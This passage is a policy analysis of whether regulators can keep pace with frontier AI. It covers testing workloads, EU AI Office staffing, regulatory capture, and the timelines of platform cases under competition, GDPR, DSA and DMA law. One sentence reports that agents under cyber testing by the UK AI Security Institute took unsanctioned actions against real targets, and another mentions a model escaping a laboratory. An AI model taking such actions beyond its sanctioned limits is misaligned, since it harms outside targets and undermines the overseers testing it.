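The last column is even weaker evidence. Its two run rates, which project a year's revenue from a recent period, are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They also cover worldwide sales, whereas the original $25 billion covered only the United States.

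Staff should not grow in proportion to revenue anyway. If a developer sells the same model to ten times as many customers, an evaluator still has to run the simulated cyberattack only once for that version. More users do bring more incidents to investigate, but most of the testing depends on how many models there are and how many dangers each one might pose:

staff for testing = developers × models a year × risk areas × people per test × length of test in years

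If six developers each release three important models a year, and the government tests each model for the five risks in the EU tender, it will run 90 tests a year. Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat may need up to a dozen auditors. If each test takes a dozen people one month, the work comes to 1,080 person-months, or 90 people working full time for a year. The number of people needed rises in proportion to the number of models, regardless of the developers' revenue.

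These 90 people only run the tests. Others have to design them, judge the results and oversee private auditors, so a total in the hundreds is plausible, but the thousands in the last column are not a sensible target. At €150,000 each, the 90 would cost €13.5 million a year. The EU tender could not fund testing on this scale, because it provides only about €3 million a year over three years, and much of that pays for building tests.

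### The buyer who cannot judge

A government can outsource running a test more safely than judging whether the test was run well. Suppose a contractor reports that a model broke into a simulated network in 4 of 100 attempts. The model may be poor at hacking, or the contractor may have given it clumsy tools and too little time, and a determined attacker using the same model would succeed in 40. An official who has never run such a test couldn't tell from the report which explanation was right.

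Checking a contractor's test takes much less work than running the whole test, provided the checker is competent. An engineer at the agency could build better tools and repeat ten attempts. If the true success rate is 40%, at least two of the ten will succeed about 95% of the time, compared with about 6% of the time if the true rate is 4%. Ten attempts are usually enough to reveal a serious underestimate, but the agency needs someone who knows what better tools look like. It could instead pay a second contractor to repeat the test. If the results differed, though, the agency would still have to decide which to believe.

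The AI Office's tender shows how much judgment a government can hand to contractors along with the technical work. The contractors help to define the dangers, propose the thresholds, build the tests and draft the template for reporting results. They also brief the Office regularly on new risks. The thresholds are developed in joint workshops, where the Office can challenge them, but it needs its own specialists there to do so.

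Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body can rely more on generalists when it oversees private auditors instead of testing products itself, but their figures only partly support this. Specialists make up no more than a fifth of the public staff who oversee financial securities, but 70–90% of those who oversee accounting, where private firms do most of the auditing. The share is also 70–90% in medical devices and aviation, where the state examines the products itself. A government that buys the technical work may need fewer experts, but still need specialists to oversee it.

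Governments also learn by running the tests themselves. In several of the nine industries, including aviation, public bodies used years of access to information to write clearer guidelines, which then allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. Frontier AI has few settled methods. A government that outsources all its testing now may never learn enough to write good specifications, and the firms that learn the most may have little reason to share what they know. Stein and colleagues therefore advise public institutes to run critical audits themselves, partly to build their own skill.

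The EU seems to be moving in this direction. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the European Commission promises to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier models before release. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the agency is small for such a demanding job.

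### Clearances, capacity and ties

Representative Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. This applies to most commercial evaluators, but it is a weaker objection to contracting in general, because the federally funded research centres described earlier employ people with clearances, and agencies could sponsor more such centres.

Capacity is the harder problem, both for the state and for its contractors. Gottheimer's own bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30. According to MeriTalk, the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. An agency with too few testers would therefore let models through without finishing their evaluations. Standing contracts could help with a rush of releases, but the agency would have to sign them well in advance.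 In the EU, nine months passed between the opening of the tender and FAR.AI's announcement that it had won.

There are also few competent contractors. SecureBio (2026) develops biological tests for the AI Office and earlier won a similar contract from the American centre. Both benefit from its experience, but if its methods miss a danger, both governments may miss it. When the UK institute bought a review of its own risk assessment methods in October 2025, it received one tender. The notice on Find a Tender, another British procurement register, gives the reason as an "absence of competition for technical reasons".

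Having the government pay the contractor avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company pays its own auditor. But the contractor may have recently worked for the company it audits, or hope to work for it soon. Stein and colleagues note that many government-appointed auditors have such conflicts, often because they also do consulting.

Funding can create ties to industry even without a contract. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It concludes that the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest on the panel. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because members must publish declarations of interest, which let outsiders look for such funding. The council is more persuasive when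 it warns that a developer could have the resulting decision overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial.

The 12-month check on contracts reduces this risk but does not remove it. A specialist could leave a developer, wait a little over a year and then evaluate that developer's model for the Commission. A longer period would make the Commission's decisions easier to defend but exclude more of the people who have recently worked on frontier models and know how to test them.

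## Why regulators are said to fall behind

A government can have legal powers, money and good contractors and still act too late. Scholars argued this long before frontier models existed, and the literature on AI draws on two versions of the argument.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the older explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can still change it easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council could have kept cars out in 1905, but it did not know they would cause smog. By the 1950s, its residents lived too far from their jobs to give up driving. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

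The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the "pacing problem" in 2011. He argued that technology changes in successive waves at an exponential pace, and others have since used the term for the resulting gap between technology and legal oversight. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) illustrates the speed with the time products took to reach 100 million users: four and a half years for Facebook, two and a half for Instagram and two months for ChatGPT.

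Faster legislation would ease Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because lawmakers who act early still have to guess at the harms. The EU AI Act faced both problems. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission's 2021 draft did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes. By the end of 2023, lawmakers could see this gap, but ChatGPT was already in wide use and companies were lobbying to exclude the models behind such products from the law.

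Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that AI has a pacing problem but think the deeper problem is that most of the methods needed to regulate it do not exist yet. Drug regulators can draw on centuries of method to predict how a medicine will behave in the body, and car regulators have a long record of accidents. Without such methods for AI, the article argues, even a prompt legislature would not know how to turn its aims into technical requirements. Governments have responded by leaving the detail to standards bodies outside the state, so unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear. The article proposes a market of private regulators licensed by the state. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

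Regulators fall behind for at least five reasons: legislation is slow, agencies pay poorly and hire slowly, companies hold information that regulators lack, tests are expensive and soon go out of date, and regulators come to depend on what the industry tells them, which is known as capture.

### Slow legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models about five years and three months later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

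METR's best-known measure gives a sense of how far the technology moved in that time. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Over the long run it has doubled about every seven months:

doublings = 64 ÷ 7 ≈ 9

| Stage | Period | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the law | April 2021 to June 2024 | 38 | 5.4 |
| Waiting for the duties on model providers to apply | June 2024 to August 2025 | 14 | 2.0 |
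| Waiting for the power to enforce them | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 64 | 9.1 |

Nine doublings multiply the length of task by 512, so a model that could manage one-minute tasks when the Commission published its draft would have a successor that could manage tasks of eight and a half hours when enforcement began. Task length is not a direct measure of danger, and a law doesn't become obsolete each time that length doubles. Nine doublings may also be too low an estimate, since Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are now improving at about twice their earlier pace.

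Making the law took 38 of the 64 months. The other 26 were waiting periods that the legislators wrote into it and could have shortened by choosing earlier dates.

Other parts of the Act are taking even longer. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those dates are 80 and 88 months after the Act was proposed. Lawfare explains that the Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of technical standards. Work on the standards began in May 2023, and Hadfield and Clark expected it to finish in 2026. According to The Indian Express's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, fear of falling behind the United States and China also slowed the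 Act.

The same article describes a bill that was drafted quickly but then stalled in the US Congress. In April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan read Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model and worked with a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, to write a bill requiring safety testing. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, others were reluctant to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone, and companies lobbied heavily.

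Voluntary rules appear much faster. Gutierrez and Marchant, cited by Hadfield and Clark, counted 634 "soft law" programmes on AI, such as ethical principles and codes of conduct, as of 2019. About 95% dated from the previous five years. So there were plenty of ideas about what to require well before 2021, though most were too abstract for an inspector to use.

### Pay and hiring

The AI Office's AI safety unit evaluates the most advanced models. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the unit had 38 of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026, and that another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the same month. Commissioner Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people,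 most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. People joining and leaving could explain these small differences.

The Office has grown since December 2024. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted about 85 staff that month, around 30 of whom were implementing the Act. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on that work within a year. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance units together had 72 staff when enforcement began.

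Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why recruitment has been hard. In 2025, the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the top of that range. Shares widen the gap. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each.

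The Office in Brussels has trouble filling posts for reasons besides pay. It can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy but no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. The European Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

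The UK AI Security Institute faces the same competition from companies for staff but has recruited much more successfully. Transformer reports that the institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and it can pay more than the usual civil service rates. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, because the institute can concentrate on advanced models and has no law to enforce. Still, it shows that a government can recruit technical staff if it changes its hiring rules as well as its budget.

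The American centre, CAISI, has much less money. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year and compares this with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. Her piece is a commentary that argues for stronger regulation, and she gives no source for the budget. If her figure is right, the centre could employ about 66 people at $150,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

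### What only the companies know

Regulators usually learn of a change to a model after the developer has made it. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that companies increasingly decide the direction of AI in private, and that officials who fall behind the technology can no longer ask the critical questions. The AI Act gives regulators the right to demand documents, but this is of little use if officials don't know which ones to request.

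The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows what happens without such a right. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page report on the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) covers a panel at which Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said the investigators worked unpaid and did not have all the relevant files. He said their report left basic questions open, including how far the intrusion reached into OpenAI's own systems.

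Legal powers would have helped with the missing files, but some of what regulators want to know is not in any file. Hadfield and Clark point out that a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions, and that its developers cannot test every way customers will use it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, likewise warn that a law may require companies to disclose information that nobody can collect. In those cases the regulator has to pay for research, or make the company do it, before there is anything to disclose.

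### Tests that cost a lot and age quickly

Companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text. Frazier fears a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford tokens and the chips to run models can do the research that holds developers to account. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 worth of credits that the Hugging Face investigators used. Paying for one such investigation would take 4% of CAISSI's reported annual budget.

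Tests also become less useful as models improve. If a team starts building a test whose hardest tasks are eight times longer than the best model can manage, models will catch up in three doublings, or 21 months at METR's long-run rate. The chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with the American centre took at least 19 months from agreement to publication. A test of long tasks that took 19 months to build would be useful for two months. The designers could set harder tasks, but then every model would score close to zero in the early years, and the test would do little to show which was more capable.

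Test environments also become outdated. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that in July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing for cyber skills took unsanctioned actions against real targets. Testers therefore have to keep rebuilding the environments that contain the agents, along with the test tasks, which requires money and engineers.

### Capture

Von Knebel defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests steer state action towards private ends. Campaign donations and the prospect of a job in the industry can both do this. Officials may also come to see company staff as colleagues and defer to them. In technical fields, a company can often capture an agency through information alone, by overwhelming it with complicated material or showing it only the evidence that helps the company's case. An agency without its own experts has to rely on what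 the company tells it, so it will learn of a problem late, when the company decides to acknowledge it.

Most of Von Knebel's examples are American. Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify parts of its own work, and this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, in which serious safety faults went unnoticed. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's drug review, and as this dependence grew, approvals became faster and more drugs were later withdrawn. This is a correlation, and faster approvals could lead to more withdrawals even at an agency that did not depend on industry fees.

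An expert group that wrote ethical guidelines on AI for the EU had only four ethicists among its 52 members. It removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Industry representatives then praised the result as a "positive vision". The guidelines still won praise around the world, so the exercise was not simply a failure.

Von Knebel also cites contrary studies, which find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later join the industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office. Banning such moves would address this, but it would also make public jobs less attractive to specialists, who already earn far less in them than they could elsewhere.

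Regulatory capture is harder to measure than a salary or a timetable, and nobody has shown that it has delayed a decision by the AI Office, but the conditions for it are present. Von Knebel finds that regulators with few staff and little money depend more on the companies they oversee. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on the company under investigation for both files and computing.

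### The work in one busy month

To see what the staffing figures mean in practice, suppose developers release eight frontier models in one month, and a public body tests each for four of the five risks in the EU tender, leaving out the sociotechnical ones. Each test takes twelve people two weeks.

work = 8 releases × 4 areas × 12 testers × 2 weeks = 768 person-weeks

Finishing 768 person-weeks of work in a month (about 4.33 weeks) would take about 177 people working full time. If all 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit did nothing else, they would need about 20 weeks. In that time, developers would release another 37 models at the same rate. The 90 technical staff that the British institute had in August 2025 would need eight and a half weeks.

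Eight releases a month is a heavy load. The earlier schedule of 18 major models a year needed only about 90 people, and many releases are minor updates. If half of the eight needed full tests and better software halved the labour in each, 44 people could do the work, which is close to what the Office has now. The result depends mostly on how many releases the law treats as new models, which is partly the regulator's choice. But the calculation leaves out the staff who design tests, read companies' documents or investigate incidents.

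### How defenders of regulation reply

A law that states a general duty does not have to be updated for every new model. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* argues that regulators can pursue lasting aims, such as health and safety, without keeping requirements that suit older technology. Its two writers work for a company that sells AI for legal compliance, but the AI Act supports their argument. The Act counts a model as high-impact if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the definition moves with the frontier. It also requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming any particular test. However, it presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is high-impact, and that threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it.

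Under general duties, the regulator rather than the legislature has to decide what "state-of-the-art" currently means and defend that decision against a company's lawyers. The same article in The Regulatory Review recommends that agencies employ more technologists. If an agency cannot hire them, a broad duty may be no better than an outdated detailed rule.

Regulators can also use existing law in some cases. The Commission opened an investigation into X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act against model providers. It has since designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the same law. But that law does not govern how companies build or train their models, as the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out in an analysis summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It is therefore easier to apply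 to a harmful product than to a model's escape from a laboratory.

The best control for some dangers may have nothing to do with AI. Someone who wants to make a pandemic virus still needs a laboratory and materials, and Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on those could work better than controls on language models. Such controls would not go out of date when a new model appeared. They also doubted that models add much to what Wikipedia offers, but they were judging the models of about 2023, so their doubt is no guide to today's. The argument for controlling laboratories doesn't depend on it. Laboratory controls would do nothing about cyberattacks, though, because an attacker needs only a computer.

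Some delay protects people, because companies cannot plan for rules that officials can change overnight, and voters cannot easily influence them. Verfassungsblog supports giving the Commission wider powers to update the Act, but accepts that this reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, because the Commission could then act without the active approval of Parliament and the member states, though either could still object to a change. The long period before enforcement also allowed companies, academics and civil society groups to take part in a consultation of several months on a code of practice. Due process is a fair explanation for much of the 64 months, but it doesn't explain why the safety unit went a year and a half without a permanent head.

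A government could also try to slow the technology down. A post on Verfassungsblog criticizes European lawmakers for dismissing this option too readily. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for slower development of the most advanced models. At the Broadband Breakfast panel, Lee Tiedrich, a former adviser at NIST, said pauses do not work. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University was less sure and thought the companies wanted time for governance to catch up.

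### What money could change

Funding would help most with access to computing power. Ten investigations a year on the scale of the Hugging Face one would cost $4 million in credits, and a public body that bought its own credits would not have to ask the company it was investigating for them. Funding could also pay for several teams to build tests at the same time, so that a replacement was ready when models became too capable for the current test.

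A larger budget would also help a good deal with hiring, and the sums are small for a government. At €150,000 each, the 177 testers in the example would cost about €27 million a year. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $177 million, about a twelfth of what the FDA reportedly spends on regulating drugs. But the AI Office could not pay such salaries under its current pay scales, and more money would not let it hire Americans or Britons.

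More funding would only partly reduce capture. An agency with its own experts can check what a company tells it, but a large staff isn't enough to prevent capture. The US has about 1,800 public staff auditing aviation, and its regulator still let Boeing certify parts of its own work. Funding would also pay for people who know what information to ask for, but only a law can make a company provide it.

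More money would not have brought the Trahan and Obernolte bill to a vote, and legislatures also have to approve public funding. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts at the AI Office to handle enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Office will then need several months to fill them.

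## How platform regulation went

People who doubt that regulators can keep up with AI usually point to online platforms. Google, Facebook and TikTok reached hundreds of millions of people while governments were still working out which rules applied to them. But the best-known cases against these companies took between 15 weeks and almost 14 years, and the reasons for delay differed among the slow ones.

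How long a case takes also depends on where one stops counting. After a regulator decides a case, it often has to defend the decision in court for years. The end point that matters for users is the change to the product, which can happen long before the final judgment.

### Google Shopping

Google ran both a price-comparison service for online shops and the search engine through which people found rival services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), Google placed its own shopping results at the top of the page in 13 European countries, in boxes with pictures and text. Rival services appeared as plain blue links, which Google's algorithms could push further down.

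The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google on 30 November 2010 after search companies complained, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2010). IBTimes UK's *Google hit with record $2.7 billion fine over shopping search monopoly* reports that the Commission reached a settlement agreement with Google in February 2014, abandoned it that September after more complaints, and brought charges in April 2015. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2,424,495,000. It also gave the company 90 days to end the conduct or face further penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017).

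| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to charges | November 2010 to April 2015 | 53 |
| Charges to fine | April 2015 to June 2017 | 26 |
| Fine to first judgment | June 2017 to November 2021 | 52 |
| First judgment to final judgment | November 2021 to September 2024 | 34 |
| Total | | 165 |

More than half of the 165 months came after the decision, but Google had to comply while the courts considered the case. In September 2017 it began letting rival services bid against its own for places in the shopping boxes. Rivals objected that they now had to pay Google for a fair position. Still, the product changed after less than seven years, about half the time critics usually cite.

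Seven years is still slow, and the judgments help explain why. No rule required a search engine to treat its rivals' services like its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a dominant company does not generally break the law by favouring its own products, so the Commission had to prove that Google's conduct was abusive in these markets. To do so, it analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries. Google's ranking system was complicated, but the Commission showed how it disadvantaged rivals.

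### The monopoly case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. At the end of 2020 it sued to undo both purchases, arguing that Facebook (now Meta) had bought the companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family.

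Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's first complaint against Meta in 2021 because the agency had asserted a monopoly without supporting the claim. He let a revised complaint proceed in 2022, held a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025, and ruled for Meta that November (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

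The timing mattered because the statute the FTC had used lets the agency seek an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, whatever its position in 2012 or 2020.

By then both the apps and their competitors had changed. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, went to content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers, the kind that made TikTok popular. Boasberg's opinions of 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025.

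The court measured Meta's share of the time people spent on competing apps. That share was about 30% if TikTok and YouTube were included. It was 54% without YouTube, according to the FTC's expert, and falling. American courts rarely find a monopoly below about 70%, so the FTC would have lost with either figure.

Of the platform cases, the FTC's suit against Meta best supports the claim that technology outruns regulators, though the FTC didn't lose for lack of technical understanding. The agency sued eight years after the first purchase it challenged, and then needed more than four years to reach trial. It cited Meta's high profits as a sign of monopoly, but its experts had not tested other explanations, such as good management, or shown that the profits were unusual for a successful technology company. An earlier trial might have gone better for the FTC, though Boasberg had doubted its market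 definition since 2021.

The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal the ruling in Meta's favor (Bloomberg Government, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026), and it still maintains that Meta has kept an illegal monopoly for over a decade. The agency argues that the court should have judged Meta's position at the time of the lawsuit (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). If it wins on this point, companies will gain less from prolonging a case. The appeal court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Meta still owns Instagram and WhatsApp, and the lawsuit has not changed either app.

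### Privacy cases that ran through Ireland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. When a company operates in several EU countries, the data protection authority where it has its European headquarters leads the case. For Meta, Google and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the authorities of other affected countries can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

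The Irish authority began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 because the app did not tell users clearly what it did with their data. Two years later, it circulated a draft decision that proposed a fine of no more than €50 million. Other authorities objected, and the Board told Ireland to raise the fine. In September 2021, 33 months after the investigation opened, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy notice that November and challenged the decision in court.

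A case about advertising on Facebook and Instagram took longer. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Meta was using personal data for targeted advertising without valid consent. Meta replied that its terms of service were a contract that allowed this use. The Irish authority accepted this argument in its draft decision, but other authorities rejected it and the Board sided with them. Ireland announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, 55 months after the complaint. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users to choose between consenting to targeted advertising and paying for a version without advertisements.

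Critics often say the Irish authority has too few staff or is too gentle with companies that employ many people in Ireland. Either could explain some of the delay, but in the advertising case the regulators disagreed about what the law meant, and more engineers would not have settled that.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022 to govern how online platforms handle illegal content and other harms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to public data, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The European Commission enforces these duties itself, so a case no longer depends on one national authority. It can open formal proceedings, issue preliminary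 findings, hear the company's defence and then impose a fine. It can also close a case early by making a company's promises legally binding.

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had just launched in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos and inviting friends, and could exchange them for gift cards. The Commission feared that this would be addictive, especially for children. It opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them two days later. It also promised to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August. The case took 105 days and ended without a fine.

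It helped that the rewards were new and TikTok could drop them without damaging its main business. The alleged breach was also simple. The DSA requires a large platform to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and a regulator can ask for that assessment without first proving that anyone has become addicted.

The case against X, formerly Twitter, was slower. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It faulted X for letting anyone buy the blue checkmark, which had once shown that Twitter had verified an account's owner. It also found that X's archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission left questions about how X handles illegal content for later.

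The Commission gave X three months to comply. It did not publish the decision, but Republicans in the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) shows that the Commission had examined the verification process in detail, calculating, for example, that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds checking each application. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) adds that officials demanded X's internal documents and relied on evidence from civil society groups. Alaphilippe works for one such group, EU DisinfoLab, but also criticises the Commission for the length and secrecy of the proceedings.

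The Commission imposed two larger fines in 2026, both on Chinese online marketplaces. It fined Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million on 20 July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Investigators found counterfeit goods, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics still on sale on AliExpress after they had been flagged. The Commission also found that the company had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options.

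To reach that finding, officials had to compare a company's account of its safeguards with how they worked in practice. The Commission will have to make a similar comparison when it reads an AI developer's risk assessment. But illegal toys are easier to find than dangerous capabilities, because an inspector can search the site for them.

| Case | Opened | Latest step | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw them, August 2024 | 3½ |
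| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31, undecided |

The three fines came an average of about two years after the case opened, compared with six and a half for Google Shopping. This average makes the DSA look somewhat faster than it is, because it leaves out cases that are still open. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that the Commission issued its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. Meta now has several months to defend itself, so a fine would come at least 31 months after the case opened, and probably much later.

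A fine does not necessarily fix a product. Temu had until 28 August to submit a compliance plan, and the Commission then had to judge whether the plan was good enough. Binding promises can be quicker. The Commission closed a separate TikTok case this way in December 2025, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025). On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's promise to make complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram easy to find, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

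The Commission can at least begin inquiries quickly. An EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also adopted in 2022, sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The Commission designates them, mainly by size. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, and may not combine a user's data from different services without consent. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove that the conduct harmed competition, the two steps that took up much of the Google and Meta cases. It can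 fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a first breach.

The first gatekeepers had to comply with these rules from 7 March 2024. Less than three weeks later, the Commission opened a case against Meta's requirement, introduced after the Irish decision, that users either consent to targeted advertising or pay. It fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. According to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*, the Commission objected that Meta offered users no equivalent free version that combined less of their data.

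The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that fewer than 0.01% of users paid for the versions without advertisements. Judge Boasberg used this figure as evidence that people don't much mind Meta's advertisements. It also suggests that five years of privacy enforcement had changed what users saw on screen but not what happened to most people's data. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would offer a free option with less personalised advertising from January 2026, 22 months after the DMA case began.

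The DMA was faster because lawmakers had already learned from the slow cases. They could ban gatekeepers from favouring their own services because the Commission had spent years showing how Google did it. Such rules do less against harms that nobody has studied yet, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

### What caused the delays

The table sorts the slower cases by cause. The ratings are judgments based on the events described above, because no regulator publishes an account of why it was slow.

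| Case | No specific rule | Litigation and rights of defence | Politics and trade | Too few staff | Technical ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Main cause | Main cause | Some effect | Unclear | No sign |
| FTC against Meta | Some effect | Main cause | Unclear | Unclear | Some effect |
| Privacy cases in Ireland | No | Main cause, with disputes between regulators | Possible | Possible | No sign |
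| X | No | Main cause | Possible | Possible | No sign |
| Temu and AliExpress | No | Main cause | No sign | Possible | No sign |
| Meta under the DMA | No | Main cause | Possible | Unclear | No sign |

Technical ignorance did not decide the outcome in any of the six rows. It came closest to doing so when the FTC allowed the purchases in 2012 and 2014 and later decided they were harmful. But there the FTC failed to predict how a market would develop, which the founders of Facebook's rivals could not reliably predict either.

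Litigation and rights of defence appear as a main cause in every row. Companies are entitled to see the evidence against them, reply to it and appeal, and rich companies use these rights fully. The DSA and the DMA kept these rights and shortened cases mainly by reducing what the Commission has to prove.

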